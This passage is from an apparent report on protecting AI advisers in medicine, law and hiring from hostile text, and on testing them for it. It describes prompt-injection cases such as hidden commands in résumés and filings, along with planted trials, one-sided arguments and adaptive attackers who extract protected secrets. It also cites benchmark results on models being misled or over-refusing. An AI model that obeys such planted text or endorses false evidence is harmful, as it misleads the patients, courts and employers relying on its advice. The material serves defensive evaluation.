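An organisation can also limit the harm from hostile text by setting rules for how it uses an adviser. It can choose which documents the adviser reads, show readers where each claim came from, have someone else read the case, and keep some decisions away from the adviser.

### Restricting the adviser to vetted documents

A hospital could let its adviser search only a library of guidelines, drug information and research reviews that hospital staff have approved. The clinic's commands, invented trial and one-sided arguments would then not reach the adviser unless the clinic got its text past the people who approve documents or broke into the library.

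The restriction takes staff time and reduces coverage. In a hypothetical library of 500 documents, a pharmacist who spends 20 minutes a year rechecking each one would spend about 167 hours a year in total. The library won't cover the clinic's own brand of injection, but it is still useful for the adviser to tell the patient that. Effective new treatments will also be missing until somebody reviews them. A library can't replace a résumé, a complaint or a court filing, because the organisation needs the adviser to assess the document itself.

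A hospital can't assume that everything in its own systems is safe. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point out that instructions could arrive inside clinical notes and documents that a hospital imports from elsewhere. Vetting a library of documents also doesn't check the data the model was trained on. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in only 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

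### Showing where each claim came from

When an adviser endorses a seller's claim in its own neutral voice, users can't see that the claim came from the seller. A good display of sources makes this clear. "The clinic that sells these injections reports that most patients improved" is more useful than "most patients improved" with a small link after it. If the display also shows that three pages rely on one study, users can see that the pages' agreement isn't independent confirmation. Displaying sources helps much less when a command makes the adviser leave something out, or when an adversary builds an argument from true and properly sourced facts.

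American intelligence agencies follow a sourcing directive, ICD 206. According to *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, it requires sourcing information that lets readers retrieve the original sources to check an analyst's interpretation and look for missing context. An adviser's operator could go further and store the text that the adviser received. The stored text would still be available if the clinic later edited its page, and it would include any sentence that the live page hides from human readers.

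A reader who spends two minutes checking each of a dozen claims needs 24 minutes, and hardly anyone opens even one link in an AI summary, as described earlier. An organisation could reasonably ask staff to check only the one or two claims that would change the decision if they were false.

### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence services have long had to use reports from people who might be lying. Many grade each report on the Admiralty scale, which uses a letter to rate the source and a number to rate the information. NATO's version, which Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511*, dates from January 2003.

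| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two grades "must be considered independently of each other", because a reliable source can pass on a false report and a known liar can pass on a true one.

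Suppose a hospital grades the clinic's claim that a trial showed its branded injection works. The hospital has no record of the clinic's earlier claims, so the clinic gets an F, the letter for "a source which has not been used in the past". Nobody else has tested the brand, so the claim can't be compared with other evidence and gets a 6, which makes the full grade F6. A medical journal that has usually been right reports that exercise reduces knee pain, and separate trials confirm it, so that claim is B1. A claim from the same journal that nobody could yet compare with other evidence would be B6.

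The comparison guide then repeats the clinic's claim. This repetition cannot raise the number to 1, because that grade requires certainty that the new report comes from a different source. But a claim can still get a 2 when independence "cannot be guaranteed", provided that the "quantity and quality of previous reports" make it likely enough. A writer with thirty websites could try to supply the quantity, so anyone who applies the scale to web pages should group pages that may share an owner before counting them.

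*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) explains that an officer gives a source an F when there is no evidence for judging it, either because the source is new or because it has never supplied relevant information. An F is therefore not a worse grade than E, and software that scored the letters in descending order from A to F would rank an honest newcomer below a proven liar.

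The scale works best against forged authority, because an unknown site gets an F however official it looks. It is weaker on motive, since a source can earn a B over several years and then have something to sell. The UK's College of Policing has staff grade the source and also establish how it knows the information, which would be useful to ask about the comparison guide too. Graders cannot apply the scale to an argument that adds no facts.

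An adviser could apply the scale only if somebody supplied the sources' track records. Even then, it might not act on its own grades, since some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested recognised the better track record and ignored it. Without records, a model has to rely on general impressions. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares such impressions with expert ratings for 2,302 news outlets, but even a model that agreed perfectly with the experts could supply only the letter, and only for outlets that experts have rated. It would be safer for ordinary software to assign the letter from a log of past claims, and for the adviser to propose the number and give its reasons to a person.

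### A second reading

A second reader should work from the documents without seeing the adviser's recommendation. Someone reading a printed résumé can't see white text, so if a command hidden in that text changes the adviser's recommendation, the two assessments will differ. A second reader who writes down the criteria beforehand is also harder to persuade with an argument about what "best" means.

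Planted evidence can deceive both readers. If each misses 30% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9%. But if the same forgeries deceive both, the figure stays close to 30%. The second reader therefore needs to search for evidence separately, which takes longer. Hu and colleagues found that a second copy of the model reading the same text is an even weaker check.

Reading every case twice uses up much of the time the adviser was supposed to save. Reading a random sample takes less time. If a court's staff read one filing in ten by hand, they would have only a 10% chance of seeing any particular hidden command. But if a lawyer hid commands in twenty filings, the staff would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reading at least one of them. Sampling may therefore deter lawyers who file often, but it would do little about a person who sues once.

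Under the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system (one that recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces) until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where it would be disproportionate. The article sets no minimum number of people to check the output of systems that assess job applicants or help courts.

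### Keeping some decisions away from the adviser

A ban blocks all three routes of influence on the decisions it covers, but also removes the adviser's help, which raised physicians' average accuracy in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

Banning advisers makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse and rest mostly on text written by someone with a stake in the result. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". A narrower rule can keep some of the benefit, such as a court rule that lets an adviser sort filings by subject but not summarise their merits.

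A ban also works only on the people it covers, and only if they obey it. A court that bans its own staff from using AI can't stop opposing lawyers from giving a filing like Elliott's to a chatbot.

### How far to let advice move a decision

A decision maker who doesn't want to either obey an adviser or ban it can cap its influence. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out the best cap for an adviser that may be misaligned, meaning its reports can't be relied on to serve the decision maker.

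In their model, the adviser reports a probability, such as a 90% chance that a patient is ill. With a known probability α (alpha), the report is honest. Otherwise it could be anything. The decision maker chooses the rule that gives the highest value of

α × (average payoff with honest reports) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that other reports could cause).

The best rule has a "trust region", a range of reports that the decision maker takes at face value. On a yes-or-no question, the decision maker treats any report outside this range as if it were at the nearest end. Reacting strongly to extreme reports would give a misaligned adviser more power to do harm, and an honest adviser seldom has grounds to be so certain.

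Dworczak and Smolin apply this to a doctor who must decide whether to order more tests. Illness and health are equally likely beforehand, and both possible mistakes are equally bad. The doctor and the adviser have separate evidence, and each one's evidence is equally likely to suggest any probability from 0 to 1. If α is above one half, the lower end of the range is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α),

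and the upper end is 1 minus that number.

| Chance that the report is honest (α) | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | None (ignore the adviser) |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% |
| 0.90 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the adviser reports a 98% chance of illness, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 30%. If the doctor takes both at face value, Bayes' rule combines them into 95%. If α is 0.90, the doctor replaces 98% with 76%, reaches 58% and still orders the tests. If α is 0.75, the doctor replaces 98% with 64%, reaches 43% and doesn't order them. When missing an illness is worse than testing a healthy patient, the range shifts upwards, so the doctor should trust alarming reports more and reassuring ones less.

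A patient with no separate evidence and only two options should either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. Let α be the probability that the adviser is honest. Let G be the average benefit of choosing exercise over injections, counting cases where exercise is worse as zero, and let L be the average harm, counting cases where exercise is better as zero. Always choosing exercise yields G − L. Following the adviser yields at least αG − (1 − α)L, because the worst possible adviser recommends exercise exactly when it does harm. Following is therefore better only if α is greater than G / (G + L). If G is 3 and L is 1, the adviser has to be honest more than 75% of the time. In general, the threshold is the larger of G and L divided by G + L, so it is never below one half. It can be lower when there are more than two possible states of the world and the decision maker has a wide choice of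 actions.

For hostile text, α can stand for the chance that nobody has corrupted a given answer. Dworczak and Smolin mention a similar use, where an adversary intercepts and changes messages between two allies. But α then varies by question. It may be close to 1 for questions about exercise and much lower for questions about the clinic's own brand, so a patient who relied on a single average would trust the adviser too much on the question the clinic has targeted. The model also assumes the worst possible reports, so a cap based on it may be stricter than necessary when the clinic only wants a booking.

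A cap would also weaken a true and urgent warning, for example that a swollen knee is probably infected. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an organisation could instead send extreme recommendations for "additional tests, second reads, or explicit human sign-off". The US Food and Drug Administration has set a comparable limit on DrAid, a program that reads chest X-rays. The agency cleared the program to decide which patients to see first, but not to make clinical decisions by itself.

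The model also implies that the decision maker should never reveal private evidence to the adviser. The adviser's own evidence is fixed in the model, so disclosure can't improve an honest report but could help a misaligned adviser choose a more damaging one. This is a poor rule in medicine, because real advisers give better answers when they know the patient's history. A doctor can still follow a weaker version by writing down their own judgement before consulting the adviser.

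### Guidance from security and health specialists

In the National Cyber Security Centre's blog post, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its authority for somebody who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Buyers should therefore be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and prefer those whose makers understand how they reduce it.

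The post also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". An adviser that has read the clinic's page should not be able to email the patient's records, because the clinic is not allowed to. The rule limits actions well, but an adviser that only writes recommendations has few privileges to lose. By the same reasoning, a recommendation based on the clinic's page should carry no more weight than a claim made by the clinic itself.

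David C also advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failed ones can give an early warning.

In a Viewpoint article, Goh and colleagues argue for a framework that divides similar precautions among the people who run a hospital's systems. Nobody has yet validated it in real hospitals. Under the framework, developers screen everything the model reads, including medical notes, imported documents and web pages. Hospital security staff control access and keep logs, and a clinical governance committee decides what the model may be used for. The framework also requires "explicit clinician approval for high-impact actions", such as changing a medical record or placing a referral. For example, a discharge assistant could prepare changes to a patient's medication list,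 but a clinician would have to approve them before the list changed.

The approval step is a good defence against a command that tries to change a record directly. It is weaker when the adviser has relied on an invented trial, because the clinician then receives a plausible draft with supporting reasons. Answers that trigger no action skip the approval step and go through a content filter, which checks for harmful content and sensitive information and so may miss a polite recommendation of the wrong treatment.

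### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and some court work, and those that are part of products covered by Annex I, such as certain medical devices. The rules depend on what a system is intended for, so they probably don't cover a general chatbot that a patient asks about a knee.

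Under the security rule in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. A hidden command in a résumé fits that description well. An invented trial is harder to classify, because an adviser that reads a page and relies on it is working as designed. The article also mentions "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which might cover false evidence, but it explains the phrase with the technical term "adversarial examples". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the input problem in terms of "perturbed" examples that differ from safe test data, whereas the clinic's page is an ordinary web page with false content.

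In the European Commission's text, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system can "disregard, override or reverse the output". The system's provider, normally its developer, must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers because bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it, and points out that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. The earlier trial of AI-trained physicians gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since their course did not fully protect them from ChatGPT's errors.

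The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that it presents a serious enough risk. They must also make sure that input data is relevant, but only as far as they control it, and an employer doesn't control what applicants write. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system, which is fair to applicants but also alerts dishonest ones that the system may read text they hide in their applications.

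None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will cover high-risk systems already in use by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore install a résumé screener in 2026, leave its design largely unchanged, and never come under the Act's rules on hostile inputs.

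## Testing an adviser against hostile text

The AI Act's duties won't apply before December 2027, so an organisation that wants to know whether its adviser can withstand hostile text has to run its own test or rely on someone else's. Results can vary with the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the products planted in SearchGEO, but about half of its answers included the invented brands that Luo and Chen inserted into real reviews.

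### Deciding what counts as safe enough

The tester first needs a limit on harm, which depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital can accept one corrupted recommendation in 10,000 consultations. If hostile text turns up in one consultation in 100, the highest attack success rate it can accept is

0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%.

Nearly every search about the clinic's own brand of injection will find the clinic's pages, so the 0.01 rises to about 1 and the limit falls to 0.01%. An adviser that only just meets the limit for general questions about knees would be a hundred times too risky for questions about the brand.

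The harm also depends on who receives the advice. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a language model to score the safety of health and financial advice from 1 to 7. The same answers averaged about 5 when the judge had no information about the user and about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Tips on getting in shape may suit a healthy runner but endanger a teenager who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The researchers did not validate the judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A test of knee advice should include patients whom the clinic's injections would endanger, as well as patients whom they would not help.

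### Matched versions of each case

The tester then writes realistic cases with known right answers and makes several versions of each. For the patient with knee arthritis, suppose exercise is the best choice.

| Version | What the tester adds | What a good adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | Recommends exercise |
| Command | A hidden order to recommend the clinic | Recommends exercise and reports the order |
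| Planted evidence | An invented trial of the injections | Recommends exercise |
| Argument | A one-sided case built from facts on the other pages | Recommends exercise |
| Honest correction | A physiotherapist's letter about an injury that exercise would worsen | Changes the recommendation |
| Honest seller | The clinic's true list of patients who should not have the injections | Passes on the warning |

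When a test adds hostile or honest text to an adviser's input, everything else should stay the same, including the patient's question and the other search results. The honest additions show whether the adviser resists hostile text only because it ignores all added text.

Comparing the adviser's answers to the same cases with and without the attack can reveal damage that overall accuracy understates. Suppose an adviser gets 240 of 300 clean cases right. Under attack, 24 of those 240 answers become wrong, while 6 that had been wrong become right by luck. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%, but a tenth of the right answers have become wrong. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so the tester should run the clean version twice. If 9 of the 240 right answers become wrong on the second clean run, the attack probably accounts for only about 15 of the 24.

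Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how a single false article in search results affects a model's accuracy. They built four imaginary webs containing 15,476 articles and wrote 587 questions about them, after removing questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. Each model answered every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the answers could be found, although the human sample was small and covered only one of the four webs. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

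The test should also use requests that people really make. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and had six recent models carry out ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The scams succeeded in 11% to 35% of attempts, depending on the model. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. But as with the track records described earlier, they did not always act on what they could recognise, and during the ordinary tasks they stopped and warned the user only 75% of the time.

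### The deployed system and an attacker who adapts

A model's score can change greatly with the software around it. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 cases, adding one unreliable page to the real search results for each. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer 90.5% of the time when it received the search results for the user's question, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% inside a "deep research" program, which splits up the question and reviews what it has found.

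More searching seems to explain much of the improvement. When GPT-4.1-mini had to use its full allowance of searches, the rate was 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. When it could stop early, it often did, so the rate stayed near 74% whatever the allowance. An operator should therefore test the finished product, with its own search tool, instructions and filters, and retest it when any of these changes.

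SafeSearch shows every system the same hostile page, but a real attacker can revise the page. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against some defences that had held fixed attacks to a success rate of about 1%. NIST, the US standards institute, concluded from its own experiments with hijacked AI agents that "evaluations need to be adaptive."

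The tester should report results for several limits on the number of attempts the attacker gets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. In a test built from the contest's attacks, a single attempt at each forbidden behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts at each, the success rate approached 100% for most models.

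An attacker who can't query the adviser can practise on another model. Maloyan tested attacks on models that judge other models' answers. An attack that evolved its wording succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and attacks developed on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time.

Testers should keep some attacks secret from the adviser's developers. Google's account of its own testing, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), warns that training a model on known attacks may not protect it from new ones, even in the same scenario. If developers have trained the model on a test's attacks, a good score may show only that it has learned those attacks.

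### Resistance and openness

An adviser that ignored every outside source would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, DuET-PD, that measures both resistance to misleading persuasion and openness to correction. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. A simulated user then sends three successive messages, arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. The messages use seven styles, from bare repetition to evidence and emotional appeals.

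The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after three messages. The last two rows show the same small Llama model after further training.

| Model | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 85 | 12 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 99 | 94 | 72 |
| Llama, trained only to resist | 7 | 14 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
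| Llama, trained to resist and to accept correction | 74 | 89 | 14 | 70 |

Training the model to resist persuasion looked almost perfect when judged only by attack success on the safety questions, but the model had also stopped accepting corrections. Training on both attacks and corrections worked much better on the safety questions, although the model still abandoned 74% of its right answers to knowledge questions.

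(Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its correct position in only 27.32% of knowledge cases. That figure is a share of all the questions, including those it got wrong at the start. It kept 49% of the answers that it had right.)

The nine models in DuET-PD date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current advisers. The persuasion also came from the user, whom a model has more reason to trust than a web page. The two rates for each model cover different questions, since the rate of abandoning correct answers is measured on questions the model first got right and the rate of correcting errors on those it first got wrong. The design is still worth copying because it can identify an adviser that resists false claims only by resisting all correction.

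The right balance between resisting attacks and accepting good information depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a cautious adviser never endorses an attacker's claim but gives poor advice in 20% of consultations because it rejects good information. A more trusting adviser gives poor advice in only 5%, but also endorses the attacker's claim in 10% of attacked consultations. If one consultation in twenty is attacked, the trusting adviser makes 5 corrupted recommendations per 1,000 consultations but avoids 150 poor ones. It is the better choice unless a corrupted recommendation does more than 30 times as much harm as a poor one. Test reports should therefore include the attack success rate for each route of influence, the accuracy on clean cases, and the rates at which the adviser accepts and rejects honest information.

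Reporting results on both hostile and legitimate inputs also helps operators find safeguards that interfere little with legitimate work. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning reduced successful scams by 24 percentage points and completed tasks on legitimate sites by only 3. If a successful scam and a failed legitimate task do equal harm, the warning is worthwhile when more than 3 / (24 + 3), or 11%, of sites are scams. The break-even point for the warning that Robinson and colleagues tested was 46%. ScamWorld has only 53 legitimate sites, however, so the 3-point estimate is uncertain.

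### What no successes in 264 cases can prove

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score in Chen and colleagues' SearchGEO test came from 264 attacked cases. If the true attack success rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

With 264 cases, the limit is 3 / 264, or about 1.1%. The test therefore cannot rule out about 1,100 corrupted recommendations in 100,000 attacked consultations, although it does not predict that many.

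The usual formula for error bars would hide this uncertainty, because it gives a margin of zero when there are no successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0 to 1.4%. Its upper end is higher than 1.1% mainly because it allows for error in both directions.

The same reasoning shows how large a test has to be.

| Limit on the attack success rate | Corrupted recommendations in 100,000 attacked consultations | Cases needed if no attack succeeds | Cases needed if one succeeds |
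|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The hospital in the earlier example would need 300 cases for general questions about knees, but 30,000 for questions about the clinic's brand.

These numbers assume that the cases are independent, but SearchGEO's are not, because it used six attacks on each of 44 questions. If an adviser that resists one attack on a question always resists the other five, the test contains only 44 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 7%. The correct limit is probably between 1.1% and 7%. A hospital would care mainly about the 11 health questions, for which the limit is about 4.5% if all 66 attacked cases are independent and about 24% if only the 11 questions are.

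Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose models that estimate each question's difficulty and how much results vary. A tester could usually use such a model to estimate how strongly results are correlated across cases that share a question. This isn't possible when the adviser gets a perfect score, because the results don't vary. The safest remedy is to write more questions rather than more attacks on the same ones.

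Even a correct limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose an adviser always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest. A test of 264 randomly chosen questions has a 7% chance of including none that it fails on. An attacker who finds one of those questions can use it every time, and then all 100,000 attacked consultations could go wrong instead of 1,100.

On at least some tasks, failures cluster in particular kinds of problems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found systematic patterns in the errors of three small models on school mathematics problems, and used them to test more of the problems most likely to cause errors. A tester could look for an adviser's weak subjects in the same way, for example by trying unfamiliar brands and recent events first.

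A model that scores perfectly against fixed attacks can still fail against an attacker that adapts, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an automated attacker that revised its text over hundreds of rounds. Claude, with its default safety settings on, eventually revealed all three secrets it was supposed to protect. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so within ten rounds. Keeping a secret is a different task from judging a seller's claim, but a persistent attacker could presumably undermine an adviser's judgement too.

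### What the available tests cover

No single test covers all the versions in the knee example. In the five tests below, the attacker's text is fixed in advance.

| Test | Hostile text | Check for excessive caution | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch, Dong and colleagues | Commands, false claims, adverts and bias on one web page | How helpful the answers look | Claude 4.5 family |
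| SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues | Commands and false evidence on one to three pages | A small extra test with genuine software | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Synthetic Web, Shah and Ozgur | One false article | Accuracy without the article | GPT-5 |
| ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues | Fraudulent offers and terms | Tasks on 53 legitimate sites | Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| DuET-PD, Tan and colleagues | Misleading messages from the user | Corrections of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-7B |

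SafeSearch covers the widest range of hostile content, and its results show that a test needs to include more than injected commands. When GPT-5 chose its own searches, injected commands never worked, but other kinds of unreliable pages did. Misinformation was the most successful kind across all the systems.

SafeSearch's rates are better for comparing systems than for predicting failures in ordinary use, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the unreliable page had misled Qwen3-8B, a small model. This filter removes attacks that could never work, but it leaves a set that is more effective than a random sample would be. The helpfulness score also does not show whether answers are accurate. Among systems that chose their own searches, it averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable page and 91.4 without it, so corrupted answers looked just as useful.

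ScamWorld tests the newest models, but as agents that pay and sign up for things rather than as advisers. It also gives credit for vague suspicion. In 817 of the 1,700 attempts in which an agent stopped and warned the user, the agent stopped before the decisive evidence had appeared on the screen. The agents completed 94% to 100% of tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't suspicious of everything. But some of the fake reviews and seals appeared only on the scam sites, which may have made those sites easier to recognise than real scam sites.

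An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés should look first at tests of models used as judges, because the screener also compares texts and gives a verdict. Maloyan, whose adaptive tests cover both commands and misleading content, points out that an attack success rate measures vulnerability only to the family of attacks tested.

Developers and government institutes have done more testing with adaptive attackers, but mostly against injected commands, as in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues at Google and by Guo and colleagues at OpenAI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST's AI centre and the UK AI Security Institute worked on the paper. The organisers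 plan new rounds every quarter, which should keep the results from going out of date as DuET-PD's have. A low rate in this contest doesn't show how well a model resists invented trials or one-sided arguments.

NIST's ARIA programme comes closer to testing advice in use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three layers of testing: checking that a system works as advertised, having people attack it, and watching users in realistic scenarios. According to NIST's report on the pilot, methods for assessing robustness in a wider range of contexts are still being developed.

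### Realistic documents and real decision makers

A test of the adviser alone can't show how many corrupted recommendations people would act on, so the test should include people and give them questions they find hard. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the consistently wrong adviser won over students in 56% of disagreements in the first discussion and 35% in the fourth, as they learned not to trust it. On the final question, where students were unsure, it still won them over in 61% of disagreements. If the experiment had stopped after the fourth discussion, the students would have seemed much better protected than they were.

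Medicine has the most complete evidence, but it is spread across separate studies. A study described by Mount Sinai put fabricated recommendations into real discharge summaries but tested only models. Chanda and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues tested physicians, but the errors were either the adviser's own or ones the researchers put directly into its recommendations. The missing experiment is to plant a false claim in a patient's documents, let the adviser read them, and record what physicians then decide.

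*BABA-Bench* (2026) could supply realistic cases for testing an adviser against hostile text. It contains 47 simulations in which an AI agent acts on a patient's behalf, each built from a real case that expert patient advocates reviewed. It grades whether the agent achieves the required outcomes and follows the necessary procedure, so testers would have to add hostile documents and a score for resisting them.

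In finance, Shah and Ozgur point to CAIA, a 2025 test of AI agents facing misinformation pushed up the search rankings. SearchGEO adds 11 questions about money. Both tests measure the AI's behavior but not how investors use its advice. In law, there are real hostile documents, such as the filings in Pará and Connecticut, and SearchGEO includes 11 legal questions. But there appears to be no controlled test in which judges or lawyers decide cases with help from an adviser that has read a hostile filing.

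Baxi and colleagues tested how hidden sentences in résumés affected a model's ranking, but did not measure whom a recruiter would interview. Choi and colleagues traced an attack from poisoned sources through to human decisions, but in an artificial setting where the attacker also controlled the adviser's instructions.

An employer could run a more realistic test with old applications, once the hiring decisions are final, so that no applicant can be harmed. It would add hostile text to some copies and honest new information to others, then run them all through its own screener. Recruiters would then draw up a shortlist without knowing which copies had been changed.
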